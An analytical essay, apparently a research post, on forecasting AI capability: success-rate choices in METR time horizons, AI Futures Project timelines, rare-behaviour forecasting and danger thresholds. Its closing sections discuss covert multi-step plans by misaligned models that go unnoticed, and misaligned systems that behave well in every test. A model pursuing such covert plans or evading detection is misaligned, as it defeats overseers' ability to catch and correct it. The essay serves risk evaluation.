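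This is only moderately strong evidence. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the models Anthropic uses internally may be ahead of public ones. The evidence also concerns a company full of experts, who are unusually good at spotting mistakes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmark results may not translate directly into productivity, and proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and how many defects slip through review. Those figures would show whether people are checking less because the work has become more dependable or simply because there is too much output to check.

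### Forecast dates at 50% and 80% success

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss's reanalysis, shows how far the required success rate can move a forecast. Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's results, whose newest systems include GPT-5.2, and all four fit the past about equally well. In the linear version, ability rises at a steady rate, so the time horizon grows exponentially. In the quadratic version, ability rises faster over time. The power-law version allowed growth in ability to speed up or slow down, and the fitted curve speeds up. The fourth curve levels off and almost never reaches a horizon of a month.

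The table gives the average predicted dates for reaching horizons of one month and 125 years of human work. The two 80% columns use the definitions from the dispute over 80% horizons: a task of average difficulty for its length, and a task picked at random.

| Horizon and growth curve | 50% success | 80%, average task | 80%, random task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, linear | Sep 2028 | Feb 2029 | Oct 2030 |
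| One month, quadratic | Nov 2027 | Feb 2028 | Jan 2029 |
| One month, power law | Jan 2028 | Apr 2028 | Jun 2029 |
| 125 years, linear | Jul 2032 | Dec 2032 | Aug 2034 |
| 125 years, quadratic | Dec 2029 | Feb 2030 | Dec 2030 |
| 125 years, power law | Jun 2030 | Sep 2030 | Sep 2031 |

On the linear curve, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays both milestones by 5 months for average tasks and 25 months for random ones. On the other two curves, the delays are 2 to 3 months and 12 to 17 months, because the horizon grows ever faster and so makes the same gain in less time. The choice between the two 80% definitions therefore makes a difference of 20 months on the linear curve. Moss's remark that it moves timelines by no more than about a year is roughly right only for the accelerating curves.

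METR's horizons imply a delay between these extremes. After correction for errors in human times, the 50% horizon is five or six times the 80% horizon. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, a horizon takes 10 or 11 months to grow by that factor.

For the nearer milestone, the success rate can matter more than the shape of growth. Replacing the linear curve with the quadratic one moves the date of 50% success on month-long tasks 10 months earlier, which is less than half the delay from requiring 80% success on random tasks. For 125-year tasks, the same replacement moves the date 31 months earlier, a larger shift than any choice of success rate in the table produces. Forecasters should therefore settle how reliable the system has to be when the work takes a month, but consider first whether growth will speed up when it takes much longer.

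The intervals around these dates are wide. For 125 years at 80% on random tasks, the power-law curve's 95% interval runs from September 2029 to March 2035, and Moss considers the intervals too narrow because they treat human times as exact. The spacing of the dates suggests that Moss counts about 730 hours in a month, the length of a full calendar month. Using a working month of about 167 hours would make the linear dates for the one-month milestone about nine months earlier, a shift nearly as large as METR's gap between 50% and 80%.

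Newer measurements do not clearly show which curve fits best. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, the 50% horizon would reach 730 hours in about April 2028, between the dates from the power-law and linear curves.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, originally tied its model to the 80% horizon. The main milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. He also shortened his estimate of the current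 doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. These and other changes moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

At a constant four-month doubling time, Kokotajlo's revision of the required horizon from three years to one alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. Changing the required success rate would have shifted it more. Under METR's shared-slope fit, a one-year horizon at 50% success would arrive nearly 10 months before one at 80%, and a one-year horizon at 99% would arrive about 22 months after the one at 80%. Nobody has shown that 80% is the success rate at which a company would let its engineers go. The one-year task length was also a judgment, so errors in the two choices could cancel or add up.

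By August the forecasters had doubts about this anchor. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, noted that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate. The forecasters added two other anchors, company revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies).

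The uplift method can be checked by hand. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20. That difference has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. The starting value is uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. In Anthropic's staff survey, the average was 4.

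An advantage of uplift over horizons is that it already accounts for the time lost to unreliability, since an engineer who spends all afternoon repairing an agent's mistakes doesn't work much faster. Reliability therefore also limits uplift. If engineers still have to spend 10% of the original working time on checking and repairs, the speed-up cannot exceed tenfold, however hard the tasks the AI can do. An uplift of 20 requires them to spend less than 5%. Early gains could come from handing over more kinds of work, but later gains depend on people being able to stop checking, so steady exponential growth in uplift is a strong assumption.

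The three methods gave similar dates in August, but the forecasters' overall medians for the Automated Coder differed by up to more than two years. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029, and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive in October 2070 or later.

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the views of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they took the assessment to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define that arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than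 have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

The five simple methods in the November update do not start from a success rate. One extrapolates "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate, and gives July or September 2027. Another extrapolates the share of Anthropic's research tasks at different levels of automation and gives late 2027. Self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. The forecasters also kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate of the acceleration, and the median of those runs was February 2027.

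So the update no longer depends on choosing between 50% and 80%, but it still depends on how reliable the milestone requires AI to be. A company that dismissed its researchers would have nobody to notice when an experiment went wrong. The 1.7-fold acceleration came from people and AI working together, and extrapolating it to AI working alone assumes that reliability will improve enough in the meantime. The forecasters may be right about that, since an error rate that halves every few months soon becomes small, but a measured speed-up provides less evidence for this assumption than for any other part of the forecast.

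### Rare behavior at deployment scale

When the danger is a rare lapse in a widely used system, tests of ordinary size cannot rule it out. Three thousand runs without a lapse are barely enough to exclude a rate of 0.1%, and even that rate would produce a million lapses in a billion requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate such risks from much smaller tests.

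The method relies on some requests being much more likely than others to bring out a given behavior. For each request in the test, an evaluator estimates the probability that the model's response will show the behavior, either by sampling many responses or, when the target is a fixed text, by calculating the probability that the model would produce it. The estimate is useful even if no ordinary test run would ever show the behavior, because a probability of one in 10,000 is much more worrying than one in a billion.

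They then use extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. If p_max is the largest probability expected among n requests, their scaling rule amounts to

−ln p_max = C × n^(−c)

where the constants C and c come from the highest probabilities in the test. Every tenfold increase in the number of requests therefore multiplies −ln p_max by the same fraction.

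Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The value of −ln p_max falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies it by two thirds. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then have a chance of about 0.2%, the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the riskiest of a million about 6.5%. A company that had tested only 1,000 requests would probably not have seen the behavior, but could expect some requests in deployment to produce it about once in every 15 responses.

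Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger samples, for behaviors that included helping with dangerous chemistry and taking power-seeking actions. They could predict when such behaviors would emerge in up to 1,000 times as many requests as in the test. But going from a test of 1,000 requests to a billion would require a million-fold extrapolation. The method also assumes that requests in deployment resemble those in the test. People who deliberately search for requests that work will find the extreme ones sooner than random sampling would.

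Researchers disagree about how much rare lapses contribute to the largest risks. *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026) suggests that misaligned AI could be more than 10% likely to cause an existential catastrophe even if every system did roughly what its developers and users intended on the vast majority of inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies there that most of the risk comes from systems that consistently pursue large unintended goals. He thinks rare lapses matter mainly because they make people more likely to end up with such systems. If he is right, a forecast of how often a model lapses captures only a small part of the danger, because a consistently misaligned system might behave well in every test.

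### Success rates in danger thresholds

Most published danger thresholds don't specify a success rate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its "high" level for AI self-improvement as an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for AI that could "fully automate" the work of an entry-level remote researcher. "Fully" implies high reliability, but an evaluator still has to decide whether it means 90% of the work or 99.9%. Anthropic has since updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

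xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is an exception, since it requires the model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. That limit applies to safeguards, not to ability. It also shows why a threshold should include the number of attempts, because a 5% success rate gives a 95% chance of at least one success in 60 independent tries.

Laws instead use the amount of training computation or the severity of harm. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's SB 53 sets a similar line at 10^26 and defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Training computation is a rough guide to both the ceiling and reliability, so it cannot distinguish them. A definition based on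 consequences does not specify how often a system must succeed to cause them.

If a capability threshold doesn't state a success rate, two careful evaluators can disagree about whether the same results show that a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July 2026 models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

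A usable threshold would specify the task, the number of attempts, the help allowed and the required success rate. Testing it need not take many runs. If runs are independent, 59 failures in a row rule out a success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, which suits a threshold for misuse that is easy to attempt repeatedly. A threshold for unattended work calls for a test of reliability instead, and 59 successes in a row rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with the same confidence.

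### Which gain would overturn a low-risk judgment

In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims nobody intended. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

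A judgment that rests on a model's limited capabilities no longer holds once those limits are gone. Anthropic's argument begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. A covert plan with many steps may fail at the first visible mistake. If the plan has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, it works 22% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it works 78% of the time. That gain in reliability alone would overturn the judgment, even though the model could do nothing new.

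But the obstacle could also be a single step. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on each of 19 steps in a plan and 2% of the time on the remaining one, so the whole plan works 1.7% of the time. Making the 19 easier steps perfect would raise this only to 2%, while raising the hard step to 50% would raise it to 41%. In this case, only a ceiling gain matters. An evaluator has to know whether a model's failures are spread over many steps or concentrated in one to know which gain to watch for.

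In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models that Anthropic's report covers, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success and information to focus on. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, although the tasks were too few and too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities.

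Occasional misreadings look like a reliability problem, while poor judgment in research could be a problem of reliability or of ceiling. On this evidence, for plans with many steps that must go unnoticed, greater reliability on long tasks is at least as likely as a higher ceiling to overturn the low-risk judgment. If the harm is irreversible, a single success would be enough, so the number of runs matters again. A one-in-a-million chance of success per run becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over a million runs. That chance also depends on how often the model would try, which capability tests do not measure.

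The reliability gain would be easy to miss. Telling a 3% failure rate from a 0.5% one takes about 430 independent tasks per model, and METR used only 38 in its preliminary test of Mythos 5. The tasks would also have to be ones the model nearly always completes, whereas METR chose its tasks because they were hard.
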